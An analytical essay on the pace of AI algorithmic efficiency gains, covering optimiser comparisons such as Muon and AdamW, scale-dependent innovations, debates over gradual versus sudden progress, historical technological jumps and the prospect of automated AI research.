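Muon and similar optimisers were up to 1.4 times as token-efficient as AdamW in the smallest models but only about 1.1 times as efficient at 1.2 billion parameters. Their extra matrix arithmetic can add as much as 10% to each step, which would cancel most of the 1.1-fold gain. On a set of benchmarks, the largest Muon model averaged 66.98 and the AdamW model 67.15. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

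Wen and colleagues did not train models that large, so the prediction is an extrapolation too. A compute-optimal run at 7 billion parameters takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations, and GPT-4 took over 3,000 times as many. The trend also depends on the amount of data, because the gain at a fixed model size increased with the number of training tokens. With a lot of data, however, two related optimisers, Soap and Kron, overtook Muon.

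Other studies report mixed results. The paper *Muon* (2025) reports that Muon used 48–52% of AdamW's operations, with a slightly larger gain in bigger models, but its comparison transferred settings between the optimisers, which Wen and colleagues consider unfair. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon saved only 10–15% of tokens in models of 100 million to 4 billion parameters, but that its advantage stayed constant or grew with batch size. Developers use big batches in large runs to keep many chips busy, so Muon may be more useful there than its results with small batches suggest.

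*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a follow-up to the tuning study, partly reversed the trend of fading gains by changing the optimiser. Ordinary Muon again saved about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters. A variant that fixes the overall size of each parameter matrix, instead of using weight decay, was 20–30% faster than AdamW, and its lead grew with longer training. At 8 billion parameters, the variant's final loss was 0.04 lower than AdamW's. By the refitted loss formula, that would be equivalent to roughly doubling the compute, though the formula was fitted to results on different text and the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

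Several large developers have adopted Muon. Moonshot used a variant for Kimi K2, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 as other models that use it. Muon is therefore unlikely to do serious harm at scale. Adoption doesn't show how large the gain is, though, because DeepSeek cites more stable training as well as faster learning as reasons for using it.

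Lower pretraining loss may also not lead to a better finished model. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that once the pretraining data were large enough, models pretrained with AdamW beat models pretrained with Muon after fine-tuning. This reversal occurred at fewer tokens per parameter in larger models. If the pattern holds in commercial models, a forecaster who relies on Muon's gain in pretraining loss would overestimate how much Muon improves the finished model.

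A reasonable estimate for now is a gain of a factor of 1.1 to 2, with the original version more likely to fall in the lower half of that range. A developer gets this gain only once, so even a doubling is small compared with efficiency that improves threefold every year.

### Ideas that fail in larger runs

Hyper-connections, which change how a transformer's layers are connected, also needed repair. Ordinarily each layer adds its output to a single stream of numbers running through the network. Hyper-connections widen this into several parallel streams and mix them between layers with a learned matrix. DeepSeek found that the method could improve models but often made training unstable when many layers were stacked, because the signal passes through one mixing matrix after another and can grow out of control.

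DeepSeek's solution was to require the entries of each mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to 1. Such a matrix can redistribute the signal but cannot amplify it, and the same is true of the product of many such matrices. The benefit is mainly stability. A test with only a few layers would not have revealed the problem.

Sholto Douglas, then at Google DeepMind, told Patel in an interview that researchers have long lists of ideas and test each at several model sizes before trusting it. He said some trends continue as expected, but changes that help small models can hurt large ones, and nobody knows in advance which ones will. He agreed with Patel that for every smooth curve in a published report, there are abandoned ones that flattened out. He also said laboratories must keep training large models, because a team that works only on efficiency at small scale may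 end up with methods that do not scale.

Douglas gave no failure rate, and companies rarely publish their failures, so it is hard to tell how common they are. His account implies that published scaling curves are a selected sample. A forecaster who sees only the recipes that scaled well will overestimate the chance that the next one does. However, developers still use transformers. If most ideas failed after a hundredfold increase in compute, developers would have had to replace nearly everything since GPT-3.

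Small gains are also hard to detect. On Kaplan and colleagues' scaling curve, a 1.1-fold gain in compute efficiency lowers the loss by only 0.5%. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, doubling one optimiser's learning rate erased its lead over another. The optimisers' ranking could also change late in a run, as the learning rate declined, so stopping early to save compute sometimes led to the wrong choice. A laboratory that tests hundreds of ideas in small runs will therefore select some that did well only because of luck or better tuning.

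### Improvements that need scale to be noticed

Small-scale tests can also lead researchers to reject an idea that would have worked in a large model. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Josephson and his co-authors tried to find out how common such ideas are. They reviewed the GPT, BERT, Llama and DeepSeek families and tested some of the changes in a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. They called an advance compute-independent if it helped at that size.

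Three compute-independent changes (layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention) together gave a gain of about 3.5 times. The compute-dependent changes, all of which altered the attention mechanism, had no effect on the small model or made it slightly worse. Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances give large models a gain of 10 to 50 times or more, and suggests that they account for perhaps 99% of cumulative progress. Nearly all of that comes from the transformer and its derivatives.

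The classification is less solid than it looks from these numbers. Tests at one size cannot show that a gain grows, so the classification also relies on where each method appeared in the literature. One of its examples, multi-query attention, lets several parts of the attention mechanism share keys and values to save memory. Developers adopted it as models grew because memory had become a problem, and Josephson gives its gain in training compute as 1, meaning no gain. FlashAttention saves time on the chips but does not reduce the number of operations. The classification therefore puts different kinds of benefit under one label.

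Small experiments can detect the transformer's advantage over LSTMs, even though that advantage grows with compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, it was already about six- to eightfold in runs of around 10¹⁵ operations. When a gain like this is obvious in a small model, researchers would find it with little compute but underestimate its benefit at larger scales.

Tom Davidson, who extended Cotra's model, objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few laboratories can afford frontier runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment may now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, which is minor beside the training of GPT-4 but far more than most outside researchers can afford. Such mid-sized experiments may be enough to identify ideas that need scale. This seems right, and it means that a laboratory needs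 a lot of compute for research but does not have to test every idea at full size.

### The compute that past innovations needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the total operations and computing speed needed to develop each one. Among innovations that took significant resources, these requirements doubled every year.

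That is fast, but slower than the fivefold yearly growth in training compute for frontier language models. Over three years, the compute needed for a demanding innovation would rise 8-fold, while the largest runs would grow 125-fold. If both trends continued, experiments of this kind would take a shrinking share of the leading laboratories' compute but become harder for anyone with a fixed budget.

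Barnett also considered how regulatory caps on research compute would have affected the innovations. Half would still have been possible if each project had been limited to the number of operations used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100 chips. He concluded that such caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. This is the best evidence that many useful changes take little compute to discover, and it weakens the view that only large laboratories can find them.

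Barnett counts a minor adjustment and a major redesign equally, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress. Josephson argues that a few large advances produced most of the gain. The list also includes only ideas used in successful models, so it leaves out what developers spent on the ones they abandoned. Developers also had to learn which discoveries made with little compute would work in a model the size of Llama 3, and that can take much more compute than the discoveries themselves.

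## Gradual gains or sudden jumps

Efficiency could rise threefold a year through many small improvements or through an occasional very large one. A forecaster can safely use the average rate if the improvements are small and frequent, but if they are large and rare, that forecast will be too high in most years and much too low after a breakthrough. Language model efficiency seems to have improved mostly gradually. The largest known changes of method were each worth roughly one to two years of ordinary progress when they were introduced, although scores on individual benchmarks have risen far more abruptly.

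### Efficiency, the best model and a single score

Efficiency jumps when researchers find a method that needs much less compute for the same result. The discovery may have little immediate effect on the best available model, because developers first have to test the method on larger models and wait for the next big training run. By then they will have combined it with other changes. If the gain grows with compute, as the transformer's did, most of the benefit comes even later.

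The best available model can also improve suddenly without much new science when a company spends far more than anyone before it. A long gap between releases has a similar effect, because a company that releases one model a year delivers twelve months of gains at once.

A benchmark score can jump while the underlying ability improves steadily. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model must get all of them right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 90% and then to 95%, its overall score goes from 11% to 35% to 60%. Models that improve at an even pace can therefore score near zero for a long time and then pass most of the test within a few releases.

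### Counting a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term course of AI, measures a jump by how many years early the progress arrived. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a technology that stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. If a new design now reaches 800 units, it delivers 100 years of progress in five years, a jump of 95 years.

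Efficiency grows by multiplication, so the calculation uses logarithms. If the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor $G$, and efficiency had been improving by a factor $r$ each year, then

$$\text{jump in years} = \frac{\ln G}{\ln r} - \Delta t$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time since the previous best result. The subtraction removes progress that was due anyway. For the same reason, AI Impacts (2019) does not count a hundred years without progress followed by all the expected progress at once. The table leaves out $\Delta t$ and gives the ordinary progress that a gain is worth.

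| Size of the gain | At 3× a year | At 4× a year | At 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2× | 2 months | 1.6 months | 1 month |
| 2× | 7.6 months | 6 months | 3.6 months |
| 10× | 25 months | 20 months | 12 months |

When jumps are measured in years of progress at the previous rate, the same improvement counts as a smaller jump in a faster field. To get ten years ahead of a trend of 3× a year, researchers would need a 59,000-fold gain. At 10× a year, they would need a ten-billion-fold gain. A ten-year threshold therefore suits bridges and ships better than AI, where even a two-year jump would make most forecasts wrong.

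### Christiano's case for gradual progress

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute about jumps to a 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took Hanson's side in a 2018 post.

Christiano argues that when a field attracts heavy investment, so many researchers are searching that they find the easy improvements quickly, and no single project is likely to find a very large one that everybody else has missed. He accepts that an individual system may suddenly start to work when its developers learn a missing trick. But the leading projects already know that trick, so the best available performance improves much less.

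He does expect large jumps in fields where few people have worked. He thinks DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo pulled ahead because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had set the records. He expects companies to have invested trillions of dollars in AI by the time it can transform the economy, and that investment would make a similar jump unlikely.

Progress can be gradual in this sense and still very fast. Christiano counts progress as gradual if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. According to Astral Codex Ten, he gave a fast takeoff, meaning an abrupt change, about a one-in-three chance.

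The prediction depends on how broadly one defines the field. Many thousands of people work on transformers, but only a few may be working on whatever replaces them, and a large gain could remain undiscovered there. Small start-ups sometimes beat rich companies by finding such gains. Christiano can answer that a neglected approach usually starts out weak and attracts money as it improves, but the number of people already in the field does not establish that new approaches develop this way.

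### Yudkowsky's missing idea

Yudkowsky agrees that every invention has precursors, but argues that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. His main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the brain machinery that humans have, but far less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. A small addition to that machinery, selected for tasks such as chipping stone tools and outwitting rivals, was general enough for humans to build nuclear plants.

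He also uses the example of a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons releases the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 successors, the reaction falls to less than a ten-thousandth of its starting strength after 10,000 generations. If they produce 1,001, it grows about 22,000-fold. An engineer who compared the parts of the two reactors would see only a tiny improvement.

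Yudkowsky thinks AI could behave like this if someone finds an idea that lets a system learn across many domains at once, or improve itself. Added compute would then raise performance much faster than before. He doesn't expect an earlier version to have made a fortune first, partly because regulation slows the use of new products but doesn't stop a laboratory from building a prototype.

Christiano objected that this view predicts almost nothing about the years before the change. The two considered betting on Codex, a programming model OpenAI released in 2021. Christiano suggested that its revenue would start below $10 million a year and then roughly double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a massive leap within two. A long run of smooth progress therefore supports Christiano's view without counting much against Yudkowsky's,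 which concerns an event that has not happened yet.

### Byrnes on gains within a method

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes expects gradual gains from existing methods and sudden gains from new ones. He thinks that researchers working on a machine-learning problem quickly approach the best efficiency their method allows, given the available data and hardware. After that, large improvements require a different method. The opposing view is that each method has a huge number of possible improvements, together worth several orders of magnitude, that take thousands of person-years to find.

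Byrnes loosely associates his side with Christiano, who wrote in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software and data of 2017, could plausibly have come close to the best machine-learning results in about three years. Byrnes does not go quite that far, because he thinks a new paradigm may be hard to discover. He thinks learning algorithms have improved fairly little since the transformer, so he takes the history of language models as modest support for his view, but he calls the analogy with future AI weak evidence.

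This leads Byrnes to the opposite conclusion from Christiano's about how AI will develop. He expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of system rather than from language models. The system would learn without relying on human training data and would need little compute, so its developers could run many experiments quickly. If people then reach the method's limits as fast as he thinks they usually do, little time would pass between a weak version and a very powerful one.

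The almost 30-fold saving in the nanoGPT speedrun is evidence against the claim that little remains to be gained within a method. Byrnes could reply that the starting program was crude by the standards of 2024, but many of the improvements were changes to the architecture, a category he considers nearly exhausted.

A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* fitted a trend to the competition's successive records and found one main break, around the twelfth record, which coincided with a more efficient implementation of attention. Later records brought smaller proportional gains than earlier ones, but the improvement from one record to the next then stayed very regular. The records were spaced very unevenly in time, so progress that looks smooth when plotted by record looks lumpy when plotted by date.

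### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 measures of progress from 21 areas, including ship size, explosives, telecommunications and chess programs. The researchers compared each new data point with a linear or exponential continuation of the earlier data. They counted a jump if it equaled at least ten years of previous progress, and called it large if it equaled at least a hundred. They also judged whether the earlier trend was clear enough to treat the new point as a real departure from it.

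| What AI Impacts counted | At least 10 years | At least 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| All jumps | 88 | 39 |
| Clear departures from the trend | 20 | 14 |
| Measures with any jump | 20 of 38 | 15 of 38 |
| Measures with a clear departure | 16 of 38 | 12 of 38 |

Ten events produced all 14 of the large, clear jumps. On average, such jumps contributed 14% of the total progress in a measure.

These counts overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts chose measures that seemed likely to contain them. It describes the results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. The counts also depend on the assumed shape of the trend. The steamship Great Eastern was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend for warships, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allowed for accelerating growth.

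For AI, the causes of the jumps matter more than their number. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes several that involved a threshold. Aeroplanes became faster year by year, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until they had enough range. The first non-stop flight across, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner, so years of gradual improvement appeared in the record all at once. Grace points out that an observer could have predicted a similar jump, from the first intercontinental missiles, by tracking the speed of rockets.

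Nuclear weapons also involved a threshold, the amount of material needed for a chain reaction. They drew on a newly discovered source of energy and a project that cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Over a thousand years, earlier explosives had improved from about half the power of TNT per unit of weight to about twice its power. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT by the same measure. This jump is the pattern Yudkowsky has in mind, although the spending also fits Christiano's account of what happens when a large organisation enters a small field.

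The discovery of high-temperature superconductors in the 1980s caused a jump in the highest temperature at which a material was known to conduct electricity without resistance, and it also sped up later progress. The record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and after the discovery it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. If a forecaster missed such a change in pace, their forecasts would be further off each year, even if no later discovery were surprising.

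Whether progress looks sudden can depend on how it is measured. AI Impacts estimates that the first transatlantic telegraph cable put the speed of sending a short message 2,085 years ahead of trend. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words.

Neither of the two AI cases in the study contained a jump equal to ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Ratings of the best chess programs rose without one between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet's lower error rate in 2012 did not qualify either, but the researchers had only two earlier years of competition results for comparison. The best results can also follow a smooth line when one method stalls just as another overtakes it, so the line doesn't show whether the old method was still improving. In that case, an observer who extended the old method's curve would have missed the change.

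### The largest changes in language models

Epoch AI estimates that the transformer was equivalent to almost two years of progress, and Hoffmann and colleagues' correction to 8 to 16 months. At the same study's rate of 2.7× a year, the correction produced a gain of between 1.9× and 3.8×. Epoch AI warns that its statistical model cannot reliably estimate the effect of a single innovation, and the interval for the transformer runs from about one to four years.

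Even four years is far below AI Impacts' threshold. The transformer's full effect was larger, but it came gradually. In Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, its advantage over LSTMs reached 352× at 2023 training budgets, which equals about six years of progress at 2.7× a year. That advantage grew with the size of training runs over the roughly six years since the transformer's invention. The transformer resembles the new superconductors more than the atomic bomb, because much of its effect was to change the rate of progress.

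Reasoning models are the best recent candidate for a jump. Epoch AI, citing a 2025 estimate by Ho and Berg, puts the early models' gain on science and mathematics tests at roughly 10×. That equals about two years of progress at 3× a year, or one year at 10×. Long reasoning is especially useful on such tests, so the average gain across all uses of language models was probably smaller.

This gain may have come when it did because models first had to reach a certain size. Anson Ho suggests that training a model like GPT-2 to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time, although such training matters a great deal for models of GPT-4's size. If so, researchers could have had the idea years earlier and seen no benefit. Gradual growth in the underlying model would then have produced a sudden gain from a known technique, much as gradual increases in range did for aeroplanes.

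### How small gains add up to a year

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 passage in which Amodei, who works at an AI laboratory, called these improvements compute multipliers. A 2× multiplier lets a company reach a given score for $5 million instead of $10 million. He said that every leading company regularly finds many small multipliers of about 1.2×, sometimes finds medium ones of about 2×, and every once in a while finds a very large one of about 10×. He guessed that they combined to give about 4× a year.

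Two medium gains make exactly 4×, eight small ones make 4.3×, and one medium and four small gains make 4.1×. Observers who see only the yearly total cannot tell these combinations apart, but luck matters more when progress comes from a few larger gains. If discoveries arrive independently and at random, a laboratory's yearly progress will typically range from about 2.6× to 7× if it averages eight small gains a year, and from 1.5× to 11× if it averages two medium ones.

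A 10× gain makes progress much less even. Suppose one arrives every five years and the long-run average is still 4× a year. The other improvements then need to contribute only 2.5× a year. Four years out of five would look slow, and efficiency would improve 25× in the fifth, equivalent to 2.3 years of average progress. A forecaster who estimated the rate during the slow years would get 2.5× a year instead of 4×.

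Byrnes takes Amodei to be claiming at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, since three of the very large multipliers alone would make 1,000×. He cannot find innovations that add up to nearly that much, and he suspects that Amodei counts some improvements twice. In his example, a company training at 60% of its chips' theoretical speed buys more chips, and communication between them cuts the figure to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5× improvement, but a forecaster who records the growth in computing power has already counted it.

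If the company doubled its chips, it can perform twice as many operations as before. Multiplying that by a further 1.5 would wrongly give three times as many. Byrnes makes a similar point about new chips that handle less precise numbers efficiently. Engineers must adapt the training software to use them, but an outsider would record the saving as better hardware.

Published figures support him. The commenter who criticised Gundlach and colleagues for testing too few innovations listed chip utilisation in large training runs as 30% for a system in 2019, 46% for PaLM, 38–43% for Llama 3.1 and 55% for another system in 2024. Engineers worked hard throughout this period, but much of their work only kept efficiency from falling as clusters grew. Amodei explicitly counts running models more efficiently on the hardware in his 4×, so it is broader than a compute-equivalent gain, and a forecaster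 should not simply multiply it by growth in training compute.

The charge is weaker as a criticism of Amodei's overall claim. Commenters pointed out that he gave 4× as the current rate and thought progress had sped up, so his view doesn't require seven years of progress at that pace. Byrnes replied that this reading was too generous and that the easiest improvements should have come first. Others thought Amodei's multipliers obviously included better data, which would make the total easier to believe. Even if the total is too high, he may be right that there are many small gains, fewer medium ones and an occasional large one.

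### A change of pace and a leap on one test

Epoch AI's index of general capability is the best available record of whether the leading models have jumped. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later analysis, with data up to September 2026, found a rise of 14 points a year since September 2024. So the pace changed once and has been fairly steady since.

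The change still mattered a great deal. A forecaster who extended the old trend in early 2024 would have expected gains of about 8 points a year. After two years, the leading models would have been about 14 points ahead of that forecast, or nearly two years of progress at the old rate. That gap could have built up without any single release being surprising. Reasoning models probably explain much of the faster pace, but they may not explain all of it, because the estimated break comes several months before the first of them. That timing is weak evidence, though, since statistical methods rarely date such a break precisely.

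Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks much more sudden. This test puts AI systems into unfamiliar environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best of the leading models scored 0.50% when the test was released in March. The foundation later reported scores of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September. At its usual pace, Epoch AI's index would have risen by about 7 points between March and September.

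The ARC-AGI-3 scores cannot be converted into years of progress, because the test had no earlier trend to compare them with. They also depend on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard set-up and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in its context. That difference is larger than the gain from March to July, and it came without further training. Systems can now do something they could not do in March, but the leap in scores is poor evidence of a sudden gain in training efficiency.

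### Automated research

So far, people have made most of the discoveries behind these gains. If AI systems took over AI research, improvements in AI would also produce better researchers, and progress could accelerate without a single large breakthrough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that, soon after full automation, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Research would then be much faster than today. It would keep accelerating only if this feedback outweighed diminishing returns, which arise because researchers find the easier improvements first.

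Economic models of the process usually summarise it with one number, $r$, the returns to research. Each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies software efficiency by $2^r$. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and twice the efficiency provides twice the research effort, each doubling of cumulative effort takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the one before.

When $r$ is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer than the last and the acceleration fades. When $r$ is 1.5, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last. If the first took 12 months, the next would take 8.5 months and the one after that 6. In the model, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into about three and a half years, though real systems would meet physical limits long before that. Progress in the model never jumps, but anyone who extrapolated the early trend would soon be badly wrong.

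Published estimates of $r$ lie on both sides of 1, and Epoch AI discusses two corrections, one that would raise them and one that would lower them. The upward correction concerns how fast efficiency improves. Many of the estimates assume 3× a year, but Ho now thinks the rate is closer to 10×. For the same research effort, the higher rate makes $r$ about 2.1 times as large ($\ln 10/\ln 3 = 2.1$), which makes runaway acceleration more likely.

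The other correction is for compute. The models attribute all the measured progress to research effort, but some of it came from larger training runs, which increased the gains from methods researchers had already found. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips could not repeat that part of the progress. If 52% of past progress, on a logarithmic scale, depended on growing compute, this correction would cancel the one for the faster rate. If the share were larger, $r$ would be lower than the original estimate.

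Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments suggest that scale-dependent changes account for a large share of algorithmic gains, since two such changes produced most of the gain they measured. Ho thinks the bottleneck may apply less to better data, and that AI systems might speed up progress substantially just by building better practice environments. They might also discover methods that scale unusually well. He suspects such methods are hard to find, because people would otherwise have found them already, and he leans against an explosion without ruling it out.

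Compute also limits experiments, because ideas that work in small models can fail in large ones and so need to be tested there too. If a hundred times as many researchers shared the same chips, each would have a hundredth of the computing power. They could choose their experiments more carefully but could not test every promising idea in a large model.

Ho gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year. At the 3× a year trend, that much progress would normally take 10.5 years, so it would arrive 9.5 years early. At 10× a year, it would arrive four years early. Both figures fall short of the ten-year threshold that AI Impacts used for other technologies, even though the outcome is extreme, so the absence of ten-year jumps in AI should give little reassurance.

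Christiano expects automation to arrive gradually. AI systems might first double the pace of research, double it again six months later, and double it again three months after that. He sees one way the change could be abrupt. If people could use AI to speed up research but refused for some unrelated reason, and then changed their minds, the accumulated improvement would take effect all at once.

Anthropic's experience fits gradual automation so far. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. The exact share is uncertain because it is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

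A doubling would have been surprising at that share. If the work that Claude now leads once took 26% of people's time, and Claude did it instantly, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so research would be at most 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace this way, AI systems would have to eliminate half of the time research takes. They could contribute more than this calculation allows by also running experiments that nobody would otherwise have attempted. The lack of a doubling is therefore good evidence that research had not abruptly sped up by September 2026, but weak evidence about what would happen if Claude led most of the work.
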